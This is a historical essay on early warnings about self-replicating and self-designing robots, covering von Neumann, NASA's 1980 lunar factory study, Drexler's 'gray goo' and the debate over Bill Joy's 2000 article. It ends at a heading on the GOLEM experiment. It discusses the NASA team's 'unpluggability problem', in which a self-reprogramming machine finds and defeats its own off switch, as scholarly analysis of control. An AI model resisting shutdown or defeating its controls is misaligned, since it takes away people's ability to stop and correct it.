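# Early safety concerns about self-replicating and self-designing robots

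## What these robots are, and who warned about them before 2000

A self-replicating robot is a machine that makes a working copy of itself. A self-designing robot, a term newspapers took up around 2000, is one whose body and controller (the program or circuit that drives its motors) were designed by a computer program rather than an engineer. Both ideas are much older than the hardware. Mathematicians began working on machine reproduction in the 1940s, and NASA studied it for part of the summer of 1980. But laboratories did not build the first robots designed by a computer with almost no human help until 2000, and they built the first robots that assembled copies of themselves between 2002 and 2008. The fear that such machines might get out of control also predates the hardware. People who read about the new robots could connect them to existing warnings, though those warnings concerned machines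 quite unlike the ones in the laboratories.

A self-replicating robot makes copies of itself, but it is hard to decide how much of the work the robot must do. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the published report of a NASA summer study, described an extreme case in which a robot only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. The first robot has reproduced in a sense, but whoever supplied the second did nearly all the work. At the other extreme, a machine would have to mine its own ore. Real machines fall somewhere in between, so knowing that a robot copies itself tells you little unless you also know what its makers supply.

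Engineers measure this by closure, the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system can supply for itself. The human body has high but incomplete closure. It builds almost all the molecules it needs, but it cannot make vitamin C, and a person who gets none from food falls ill. Engineers therefore call a part that a replicator has to get from outside a "vitamin". The NASA team thought it might have to ship computer chips to its Moon factory as vitamins. Low closure is inconvenient for the designer, but it gives other people some protection because whoever controls the supply of vitamins can control whether the system copies itself.

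Automatic design is different from self-replication. In evolutionary robotics, a person sets a goal, such as crawling forward, and a program searches for a robot that meets it. The program makes random changes to a population of candidate robots, usually in simulation, keeps the ones that do better, and repeats. It produces a file describing a robot that no person drew, but it doesn't build the robot or make a copy of itself.

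A machine that copies itself and a program that designs other machines pose very different dangers. Each copy of a self-replicating machine can make more copies, so the numbers can multiply even if no copy is better than the first. Running a design program ten thousand times produces ten thousand designs, but there is still only one program. The label "self-designing" is misleading because none of the robots can design anything. A machine that combined the two abilities, by making copies of itself that vary, would be much more worrying.

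The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out in 1948 how a machine could copy itself. A machine that builds from a description would seem to need a description that contains itself, which leads to an endless regress. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. His machine has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that carries a coded description of all three. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and builds a new machine. The copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. The control unit coordinates the two. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the mid-century work, compares the machine to a Lego kit whose manual is also made of Lego, and which can both follow the manual and copy it. If a copying error enters the tape, every later machine in that line inherits it,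 which is how such machines could evolve.

That settled the logic of self-replication but did not address most of the engineering. Von Neumann imagined his machine in a "sea" of spare parts, which it picked up, checked and threw back until it found the right one. The parts were free and already quite sophisticated. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the design also didn't account for fuel or include any means of repair, so almost any knock from outside would have stopped it.

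### Four worries

People who have worried about these machines have worried about four separate things, often in the same paragraph.

Runaway replication is copying that continues after the makers want it to stop. It requires high closure and access to plenty of feedstock (the parts or raw material for the copies), but no malice or intelligence.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people who have the technology. Self-replication matters here mainly because one weapon that can copy itself can become many at little cost.

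Displacement means that people lose their place to competing machines, without any accident or attack. It can happen even when every machine works as its owner intended.

The remaining worry is that the machines could change in ways their makers do not direct, either because copies vary and some varieties spread faster than others, or because machines improve themselves. For a variety to spread, its variations have to pass to the next generation, as errors in von Neumann's tape would.

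The distinction matters because a remedy for one is often useless against another. An off switch deals with runaway replication, but not with misuse, because the attacker controls the switch, or with displacement, because owners of profitable machines don't want to turn them off. Undirected change might in time produce a machine on which the switch no longer works.

Displacement is the oldest of these concerns. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler wrote that machines already reproduced themselves, with people doing the work for them. The narrator of George Eliot's essay "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879) wonders whether machines might come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Neither writer had a mechanism in mind, and the first people who did were mostly enthusiastic about the idea.

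### Dyson's deserts and oceans

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants". These machines would sit on the seashore, take materials from air, water and soil, run on sunlight, and multiply until people harvested them. The physicist Freeman Dyson took up the idea in lectures in 1970 and 1972 and in his book *Disturbing the Universe* (1979). In one of his examples, a replicator would go to Saturn's moon Enceladus and send ice to Mars on solar sails to make Mars habitable. Another was an "industrial development kit" for sale to poor countries. A third would cover a desert with solar-powered factories. In Freitas and Gilbreath's retelling, one or two robots released in Arizona would multiply within a few years into a power station of a gigawatt or more, with each robot carrying its own solar panels and plugging into its neighbours.

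Dyson noticed that, oddly, once somebody has paid for the first machine, the rest seem to come free. He wondered whether self-reproducing machines would overturn what economists and sociologists took for granted, and admitted that he didn't know. *More Recent Developments* quotes his prediction that the question would be "one of the central concerns of human society in the twenty-first century".

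This is a mild warning. He came closer to a real one when he considered a seagoing version of Moore's plants, in which a single floating barge turns into millions. Freitas and Gilbreath report his objections: the barges would crowd and collide, and the wrecks would pile up on the seabed and along the coasts until they endangered shipping. One could design machines to eat the wrecks, but then somebody would have to settle how a machine recognises a dead barge, who owns it, and what happens in another country's waters. Runaway replication here creates a litter problem because there are too many barges, though none of them is hostile, clever or even faulty. This picture is also more realistic than most of the later ones.

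### The NASA study of 1980

Dyson's idea reached NASA through its head, Robert Frosch, who credited him by name in a speech in September 1979. Frosch told his audience that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon could, after 20 years of reproduction, have the capacity to make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. The following summer NASA brought some 65 scientists, engineers and staff to the University of Santa Clara in California for ten weeks to study automation in space. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recount that the study's leaders had informally agreed to keep off fully self-replicating systems because the topic was too controversial. In the third week Frosch turned up and insisted on it. Four participants then broke away to form their own team, and their work came to dominate the final report. (Robert Freitas was one of the four and edited the report,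 so this is a participant's account.)

The team proposed to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. The seed would use only local materials and sunlight to grow into a full factory, which would make useful products and more factories. The team chose the Moon because it has plentiful minerals and is near enough for people to step in if something goes wrong. Human workers there are also so expensive and so exposed to danger that automation pays for itself. Finally, the Moon has a surface and gravity, which manufacturing engineers know how to design for and would not have in orbit.

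Freitas and Gilbreath also argued that self-replicating factories were "less practical, possibly even undesirable, on the Earth itself", for social and ecological reasons. Elsewhere in the report, the team explained that a compact replicator loose on Earth could compete with people for living space and energy, and could smother them in its waste. In space it would have room to multiply. Choosing space was therefore partly a safety measure, although the team presented it mainly as good economics.

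Section 5.5 of the report, on implications, is the most careful discussion of controlling replicators written before 1986, and in some respects before 2000. The team admitted that it had spent little time on the subject and offered the section only as a blueprint for further study. The section reads like a preliminary study, with sober engineering next to questions about whether robots could have souls. But it makes a substantive argument about control, which depends on the machines' size and intelligence.

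The team thought large factories would be fairly easy to control, and it proposed two methods. The instructions passed from parent to copy would include a counter that dropped by one each generation, and copying would stop when it reached zero. People on Earth could also cut the power to one factory, or to all of them, with a signal on a special channel. This is possible because a factory, unlike an animal, which generates energy in every cell, generates it in one place and distributes it through a main line that can have a switch.

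The team was more worried about small replicators, between about 100 kilograms and 10 tons. A large population of them would behave like an ecology, and once it had built up, people might find it "almost physically impossible" to keep any control. The team's fallback was predator machines, either specialised to one kind of replicator or able to dismantle anything unfamiliar. It argued that a linearly growing supply of predators could hold down an exponentially growing population of prey, provided that destruction is much faster than replication. This works only if the predators arrive while the prey are few, because past a certain size, a population that keeps doubling outgrows any linearly growing supply of predators. The team preferred to build in limits from the start, with machines that become infertile or report for dismantling when they get too crowded.

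A factory that runs unattended for years has to inspect and repair itself and rewrite some of its own programs. The team saw that such a machine could, in principle, find any rule or switch inside it and work around it. Hard-wiring the rules would not help, since a machine that can repair its wiring can change it. Leaving the rules out of the machine's description of itself would not help much either, because Richard Laing, another of the four, had shown in the 1970s that a machine could reproduce by examining its own structure, without such a description. The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent replicator, any more than that of a person.

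The team called this the "unpluggability problem" and asked what the simplest machine was that could discover and defeat a disabling mechanism inside itself. They tentatively concluded that it would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding its own hardware. A machine lacking any one of these probably could not stop people from switching it off. The team left open, as an urgent question, whether the four together were enough.

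The counter and the power switch work on a machine that cannot tamper with them, but the team also believed that a replicator able to survive in rough, unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself, which is one of the four dangerous abilities. As far as the report resolves this conflict, it does so by keeping people in the loop and keeping the machines a quarter of a million miles away. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the team, returned to the subject in a February 1982 NASA memorandum, *Management and control of self-replicating systems*, in which he arranged the controls in three levels: autonomous, external and intelligent.

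The team also raised a simpler obstacle to unplugging the machines, one that doesn't depend on how intelligent they are. It asked whether Americans could, in 1980, unplug all their computers, or the Social Security Administration. Once people depend on a large system, they can't switch it off without consequences that nobody will accept.

The team drew on evolutionary biology to consider how the machines might change without direction. If a chance alteration in its program made one machine neglect its intended work and put everything into reproduction, its descendants would inherit the alteration and soon outnumber the rest. By the same reasoning, machines that help their own kind and dismantle strangers would spread, followed by machines that fake the signals of kinship to get free repairs, even though no designer would have asked for these behaviors. The argument is sound if the copies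 vary and pass on their variations. The team did not pursue the question of whether anyone would build replicators that way.

The team gave less space to misuse and displacement. It said that cheap fighting machines might make small wars more common, and that an enemy might slip false signals or software "viruses" into the lunar factory. A business might sell sterile factories to protect its market, but the team expected this to create a black market in kits to make them fertile again. It could not see how any government or company would hold the technology back for long. The team thought ordinary automation would cause displacement even without replicators, and that the transition would be "excruciatingly painful". It quoted a writer named Wesley, who had predicted in 1974 that machines would drive carbon-based life to extinction, and called him unduly pessimistic.

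Nothing came of the proposal. Frosch left with the change of administration in 1981, and the incoming leadership declined to fund the work.

### Drexler and "gray goo"

The most widely remembered warning came from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer and the best-known early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, which means building things by placing molecules one at a time. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", hypothetical molecule-sized machines that would do this work. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator far smaller than anything NASA had considered.

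Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reproduces a passage in which he argues that artificial replicators could outcompete living things, which work well but are not the best that physics allows. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants with inedible foliage. Artificial "bacteria", tough and able to feed on almost anything, could spread on the wind like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Such replicators might easily be too small, too hardy and too quick to stop, at least, he added, "if we made no preparation".

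Universe Today also credits Drexler with the term "gray goo", for a scenario in which tiny replicators consume the living world while copying themselves. Freitas later proposed a more exact term, "global ecophagy" (the eating of the environment), but it never caught on outside the specialist literature.

Drexler's replicators differ from the machines in the NASA report mainly in size and feedstock. A lunar factory would need ore and a power line, and would take years. Drexler's replicators would feed on living matter, which is everywhere, and would have no power line to switch off. They also would not have to be intelligent, so the NASA team's work on machines clever enough to find their own off switch is irrelevant to a tiny replicator built without one.

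Bacteria copy themselves quickly out of common materials, so the general idea behind Drexler's 1986 argument breaks no law of nature. His comparison with solar cells is weaker. A solar cell catches more of the sunlight than a leaf does, but a plant grows its leaf from air, water and a little soil, while a solar cell in 1986 had to be made in a factory. In a race to multiply, being easy to make matters as much as being efficient. Drexler assumed that assemblers would make solar cells easy to produce, but nobody had built an assembler. He later came to think that the danger had drawn too much attention.

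His warning was also conditional. He was arguing for preparation, and much of his book was about what the technology could do for people. People who retold the warning tended to mention the dust without the condition.

### What nobody had built by 1999

By the end of the 1990s, two of the four worries had come true in software. In November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris copied itself across the Internet and did widespread damage, a fair example of copying that its maker could not stop. A few years later, the ecologist Tom Ray ran Tierra, a system in which small programs competed for memory and processor time to copy themselves, with occasional errors. According to *More Recent Developments*, the programs became faster and more efficient at copying, and parasites appeared that Ray had not written. These were short programs that could not reproduce alone and used their neighbours'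 code to do it.

Nothing comparable had happened in hardware, although simple physical self-reproduction goes back to the 1950s. The geneticist Lionel Penrose made blocks that hooked together in pairs. If he put one hooked pair among loose blocks and shook the tray, more pairs formed. The chemist Homer Jacobson got a similar effect with a model railway. Both demonstrated the principle, but Penrose's pairs did nothing else, and they copied themselves only while somebody shook the tray. Around 1970 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse began work on an assembly machine, intended as the first step towards a self-reproducing workshop, but he gave it up in 1974. Even von Neumann's own scheme, on a grid of squares inside a computer, had no working version until 1995, and that one was simplified.

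Automatic design was in a similar state. Researchers had worked on evolutionary robotics since the early 1990s, but they mostly evolved controllers for robots whose bodies engineers had already built.

The NASA team had described the missing experiment. In Freitas and Merkle's summary, the first stage of the plan was a computer with one or more mechanical arms that would build another computer and set of arms from ready-made subassemblies such as circuit cards and limb sections. This is only a little more complex than pushing in the fuse. The team thought work on it could start at once, but nearly twenty years later nobody had done it.

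## Bill Joy's article of April 2000 and the replies to it

In April 2000 the American magazine Wired, usually enthusiastic about new technology, brought the worry about self-replicating machines to general readers by publishing Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines might drive humanity to extinction, and that people should give up some of the research that leads to them. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped design several microprocessors and worked on the software that became Java.

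Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998. He was in a hotel bar at a technology conference with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, predicted that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record and took home part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

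What troubled him most in it was a quotation. The writer supposes that machines come to do everything better than people, and sees two ways it could go. People may hand over more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite may keep control of the machines and find that it no longer needs everybody else. Kurzweil's readers learn only on the next page that the writer is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and still thought that the passage needed an answer. (Its first half is close to what the NASA team had asked in 1980 about unplugging the Social Security Administration, so the thought had a more respectable source.)

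Joy then read *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to succeed the human race. He flew to Los Angeles to discuss these passages with his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy had enjoyed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book, found that he had forgotten most of the chapters on danger, and now thought some of Drexler's safeguards naive.

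### The argument in six steps

The article is long and personal, with digressions on the atomic bomb, the Dalai Lama and Joy's grandmother. Joy did not number his premises, but the main argument comes to this:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortened to "GNR", all yield things that can copy themselves.
2. Copying multiplies the effect of a single accident or a single attack. A bomb explodes once, while a replicator keeps going.
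3. The essential ingredient is knowledge. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. The new technologies require neither, so small groups or individuals can use them.
4. Competition pushes development on. Companies do most of the work, the products are useful and lucrative, and nobody makes money by publicising the dangers.
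5. Defences will come too late, or will be as dangerous as the things they defend against.
6. People should therefore give up developing the most dangerous technologies, which means limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy called the last step relinquishment. For the third step he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", by analogy with weapons of mass destruction. This was the most original part of the article, because earlier writers on replicators had mostly worried about accidents, while Joy worried at least as much about an attack by a future Kaczynski. He remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

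Joy supported the fourth step with the example of the Manhattan Project. The physicists began it because they feared a German bomb, and they continued after Germany's defeat. Joy thought they did so mainly because the work had its own momentum and the first test was close. He considered the situation in 2000 worse in one respect, because habit, desire and the economic system were driving the work rather than an enemy.

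Joy's example for the fifth step was Drexler's proposal for an "active shield", a population of defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy objected that the shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world itself. This is a fair objection to Drexler's shield, but Joy then briefly extended it to defences against robots and engineered microbes, without saying what an autoimmune reaction would be in a defence against robots.

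### Which steps fit robots

The first three steps fit microbes best, since microbes already copy themselves and feed on common materials, and a biologist can grow them in a modest laboratory. Joy took his example from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, mad with grief, makes a disease that kills selectively. Joy's main concern about genetic engineering was that it would let someone make such a disease, whether as an act of war or terrorism or by mistake.

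The danger from nanomachines depended on the assembler, which had not yet been built. Joy thought the breakthrough quite likely within twenty years, after which one laboratory accident might produce gray goo. Hasslacher's news was weak evidence for that date, because a molecule that switches a current is only a component and does not build things as an assembler must.

Joy offered even less evidence about robots. He wrote that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots "can self-replicate", although only the organisms could at the time. He described no robot accident comparable to gray goo and no robot attack comparable to the White Plague. His illustrations were the Borg, the half-mechanical hive in *Star Trek*, and the pet robots then on sale. He predicted that by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that an intelligent robot would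 then be possible. From there, he wrote, it was "only a small step to a robot species" that made evolved copies of itself.

That step is not small, because intelligence does not give a robot closure. An intelligent engineer cannot make a computer chip alone, because that takes a factory, and the factory needs suppliers. A clever robot with two hands would be in the same position. The third step fails for a similar reason. An attacker who wanted ten thousand robots would have to buy motors, batteries and chips for all of them from suppliers. When Joy put the three technologies under one abbreviation, he in effect credited robots with the microbe's ability to get what it needs from its surroundings.

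An entire robot economy, with its own mines and chip plants, could overcome this. Joy took that idea from Moravec, but it is part of a different argument.

### The argument about displacement

Joy quoted Moravec's argument that in a completely free market, superior robots would do to people what North American placental mammals did to South American marsupials. In Moravec's account, the placentals were slightly more efficient, and they wiped out almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents. Robot-run industries, he argued, would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would bid up prices until humans could not afford to live. He allowed that governments could tax these industries and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

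In this scenario, the actors are large firms operating in the open, so it doesn't require small groups with secret knowledge. Kaczynski's passage also describes displacement, which happens through people's dependence on machines. In Kurzweil's optimistic version, people gradually replace themselves with machines and live almost for ever, though Joy doubted that the result would be human.

Joy's article contains two arguments, and its remedy, relinquishment, suits only one of them. Withholding the recipe for a plague makes some sense as a precaution against another terrorist like Kaczynski, but it would do nothing about Moravec's robot industries. To prevent those by relinquishment, people would have to give up intelligent machines altogether, and Joy never quite said he wanted this. Moravec's own remedy, taxes and laws, would at least address those industries.

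The dates in both arguments came from trends in computing. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, started from the retina, which makes about 10 million detections of edges and movement a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, or more than 1,000 million instructions a second (1,000 MIPS) in total. Scaling up by the weight of nervous tissue, he estimated 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain and almost 100 million MIPS for the 1,500 grams of a human brain, an extrapolation he called risky. The personal computers of 1999 fell short of the human brain by a factor of about a million, or twenty doublings. Computing power for a given price was doubling about once a year, so he expected the gap to close in two or three decades.

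He was just as frank about the robots of the day. Only about ten thousand commercial mobile robots were in use, and the companies that had made them were struggling or gone. Customers returned machines that worked perfectly for a month, then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec still hoped for a "universal robot", able to learn almost any simple chore from a program, perhaps by 2010, but it did not arrive by then. His calculation estimates how fast a robot might think and does not cover who makes the robot.

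### More and Kurzweil against relinquishment

Some of Joy's peers received the article well. In reactions collected on a University of Washington web page, the head of the university's computer science department called it extraordinary, and Scott McNealy, who ran Sun, suggested that people should spend more time on the issues. The sharper replies came from people who had thought about replicators for years and disliked Joy's proposed remedy.

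The philosopher Max More was among the first to reply, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. He argued first that relinquishment could not work, because six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and weapons. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only conscientious researchers gave up the work, they would disarm themselves and leave it to the worst people in the field. More also argued that relinquishment was wrong in itself, because billions of people were dying of diseases that the same technologies might cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.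 In More's view, Joy reached his conclusion by making relinquishment seem effective and seem to require little sacrifice.

More was careless with Joy's article. He wrote that Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking with Moravec, but Kurzweil was talking with Searle. He also dismissed the danger of genetic engineering as insignificant compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence, although genetic engineering was the only one of Joy's three technologies that already had working replicators.

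His first objection is still a strong one. Joy had anticipated it and cited a precedent. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally because they were hard to invent but would then be easy to copy, and international treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. But the Soviet Union also joined the 1972 treaty and secretly kept developing biological weapons for years. Joy also admitted that his three technologies did not divide neatly into civil and military uses, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary companies on a scale nobody had tried. He proposed new protection for trade secrets to make these inspections acceptable, along with an ethical oath for scientists and whistleblowing. He called verification difficult but not unsolvable, which seems optimistic for knowledge that, as he said himself, anyone can copy freely.

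The second objection applies only to a broad ban, and Joy was vague about how broad he wanted his to be. He wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge" but never listed them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted the dangers, said that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and reported that he often ended up defending Joy in public debates against people who thought the technologies impossible. He wrote that he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment. He considered it hopeless to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because the field was only the furthest point of an industry-wide trend towards smaller parts. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists would have the expertise.

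Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would keep developing nanotechnology but agree not to build machines that could replicate in a natural environment, a limit that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, was proposing in its guidelines. They would also agree not to build replicators that carried their own instructions for copying. Under nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would instead have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so whoever ran the server could stop the copying. Living cells carry their own instructions, and Kurzweil noted that engineers could make nanomachines safer than microbes in this respect.

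This is a better proposal than Joy's for preventing accidents, and it would suit robots well, since robots that take instructions by radio are ordinary. It does little to prevent misuse, because a terrorist would not sign the guidelines and would build a replicator that carries its own instructions. Against misuse, Kurzweil relied on regulators, police surveillance and technical defences, and he offered the computer virus as a test case. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but antivirus measures had developed along with the viruses, and he put the damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. Joy, who had worked on networks for decades, had already called replication in them a nuisance and said physical replication would be worse. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more vigorously to something lethal. They probably would,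 but antivirus companies learn from the first infections, and a lethal replicator might cause a disaster before anyone could learn from it.

### Brown and Duguid on what Joy left out

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had considered technology but overlooked society. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) called this tunnel vision. They wrote that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating the remaining steps as trivial once somebody has taken the first. One of their examples was Joy's move from replicating peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a robot species. Joy had cited a 1996 article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a peptide that helps to make more of itself, as a hint that replication might be more common and harder to control than anyone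 thought. Kauffman was not sure whether the finding was seminal or a mere curiosity.

Their main comparison was with nuclear power, and *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) gave the details. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted uranium-powered houses and cars, with only "difficulties of detail" to overcome. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country had about 100. Protest, regulation, cost, accidents and treaties had drastically slowed the technology. Genetically modified crops had met similar trouble in barely a year. One maize variety, StarLink, earned its owner less than a million dollars in licence fees and cost it hundreds of millions after traces were found where they should not have been.

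The examples seriously weaken Joy's fourth step, since competition evidently does not push every profitable technology through. They weaken the third step much less. Regulators could slow nuclear power because a reactor is enormous and needs a licence, and consumers could slow modified crops because the companies had to sell them. Neither kind of pressure works on one person in a laboratory who wants no customers, which is exactly the person Joy had written about. Brown and Duguid also counted Monsanto's decision to suspend research on sterile seeds among the successes of public pressure. That example is awkward because sterility would have kept the plants from spreading, whatever else was wrong with the seeds.

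In the 2001 version, Brown and Duguid also argue that nothing can replicate without a suitable environment. A tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums was spreading over the Mediterranean seabed, but only because it had found a suitable place with nothing to eat it. Artificial replicators would be far more delicate. Brown and Duguid quoted Merkle, an advocate of nanotechnology, who said that such systems "function in carefully controlled artificial environments" and that it was hard enough to make one work even there. Low closure gives this same protection, so the argument answers Joy on robots more directly than anything about social movements.

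Brown and Duguid also cited Thomas Malthus, who argued two centuries earlier that population would outgrow the food supply. By their account, his figures implied 256 times as many people by 2000 and nine times as much food, whereas population had grown about sixfold and food had kept up. They warned that exaggerated fear of replicators might lead to a loss of civil liberties, just as fear of overpopulation had helped to justify cruel laws against the poor. That warning is sound, but the comparison is a weaker basis for a forecast. Malthus was wrong partly because people began to have smaller families, and a replicator would not decide to make fewer copies of itself.

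They were too confident about machine intelligence. They judged computer science to be about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or learning ability of a five-year-old, which no one would write now that programs converse fluently on almost any subject. They also cited a poll at a 2000 MIT conference on humanoid robots, where experts rated the possibility that robots would "eventually displace human beings" on a scale of nought to five and collectively gave it nought. The experts knew how bad their robots were, which is good evidence about the next decade or so but poor evidence about whether robots would ever displace people.

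Brown and Duguid did accept one of Joy's premises, that roboticists were trying to make self-replicating artificial life. The work they cited for this included a 2000 paper in *Nature* by Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, who had used a computer to design simple robots, but the robots did not replicate.

### How hard it is to build a replicator

Several people with technical backgrounds thought that Joy had neglected the engineering. Tihamer Toth-Fejel had written a master's thesis in 1983 on self-testing and self-replicating machines, and after he read *Engines of Creation*, gray goo had depressed him for months. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) recalled that when he and other enthusiasts in Silicon Valley looked into the danger, they found that gray goo was harder to design than anyone had first imagined. Some scholars said that von Neumann's still unbuilt machine was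 too simple to be worth building, but people in robotics laboratories seemed to agree that it was very difficult, and a machine that could "go wild" would be even harder.

He added that anyone able to build a replicator that lived off raw materials could fairly easily prevent it from mutating, for instance by storing its instructions in several copies and checking them against each other. He was probably too quick to say that mutation would then be impossible, but error-checking can make it very rare. This is a good answer to the fear that replicators would evolve out of control, provided the builder wants to include error-checking.

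Joy's timetable depended on faster computers. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, let alone replicate, in a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. The Register made a similar point about peptides in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, an early notice in the British technology press, describing them as a very long way from machines that copy themselves.

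The difficulty of building a self-replicating machine does not show that it is impossible, since bacteria replicate themselves. Joy had also warned that a breakthrough might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had. But the difficulty weakens his argument about misuse, which depends on replicators being easy to make. If the best laboratories in the world cannot build one, a lone attacker cannot either, and there would be a long period in which only large, visible organisations could try. Joy could reply that the first success makes every later one easier, since the designs would leak. That is right for a microbe, but someone who stole the design of a robot would still need the parts.

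The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers took a middle position in *The End of the World*, a University of Michigan web page of readings. He thought the threat was real but expected other forces to counteract it, partly because the world works so differently at very small scales.

### Speeding up instead of stopping

Glenn Reynolds, a board member of the Foresight Institute, argued in 2000 that Joy's limits would prolong the perilous period in nanotechnology's development by holding back constructive work. Dangerous uses might have the advantage early on, he reasoned, but a mature technology could probably contain them.

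Ten years later the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, developed a version of this for artificial intelligence. He wanted governments to support "friendly" AI, meaning AI that will not endanger people, because AI, unlike the other technologies on Joy's list, could help people analyse the risks and benefits of all the rest, from nanotechnology to biotechnology. He thought relinquishing AI was infeasible. He also thought it was dangerous, because AI had become so central to military power that countries that gave it up would hand the advantage to the world's worst governments.

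The military point resembles More's, and it is hard to answer without a treaty that inspectors can verify. The rest of the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that defence wins in the end, which Joy's fifth step flatly denies. Neither side offered much beyond analogy, with Joy pointing to missile defence and Kurzweil to antivirus software, and the truth may well differ between technologies. Defence is easy against robots that need factory-made parts, but against a new disease the defender starts behind. The second assumption is that governments can speed up the safe part of a technology without the rest. That looks possible for broadcast architecture, since it is a design choice. It is less clear for AI, because Joy's argument about displacement was about the danger of intelligent machines themselves. McGinnis held that AI is not necessarily a threat to humans, but that leaves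 open how anyone would make sure it was safe.

### What Joy said afterwards

Joy anticipated the objection that his warnings were not new. People who knew the field kept telling him that experts had already written about all of this. He agreed, but asked whether their warnings had reached anybody. "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting," he wrote. This is a persuasive defence of publishing the article, and Brown and Duguid partly agreed. They thought that prophets such as Malthus help to prevent what they predict, and that Joy might do the same.

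In an interview with Casey Walker, Joy tied the danger less closely to terrorism. He said that a nation, a company or a single person could cause disaster, with good intentions or bad, and that it could begin with an accident or even a couple of harmless things. This claim is broader than knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and it is harder to design a policy for. He did not list the research he thought should be relinquished, though such a list would have settled his disagreement with Kurzweil. He left Sun in 2003 after 21 years. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a Wired interview from that December, he still worried about catastrophe but also talked about what technology might do for people.

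Lucas Graves revisited the article in Wired's fifteenth-anniversary issue in 2008 and reported that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had not reached the level that Joy's scenario required. This was an early check, since Joy had expected assemblers in about twenty years and intelligent robots by 2030. The date for assemblers has now passed. A quarter of a century after the article, the newsletter Faster, Please! judged that nanomachines of the kind Joy imagined were still only a science fiction cliché.

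Joy's own emphasis also changed. In an interview given after the gene-editing method CRISPR had come into use, and quoted by the blog Afflictor, he said the really dangerous nanotechnology was now genetic, because it is compatible with human biology and can therefore be contagious. He called CRISPR "almost shockingly powerful" and saw danger in AI too. He did not mention self-replicating robots or renew his call for relinquishment. He said he did not know how to slow things down and had decided to work on clean energy and other things people need.

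## The GOLEM experiment of 2000, in which a computer designed robots

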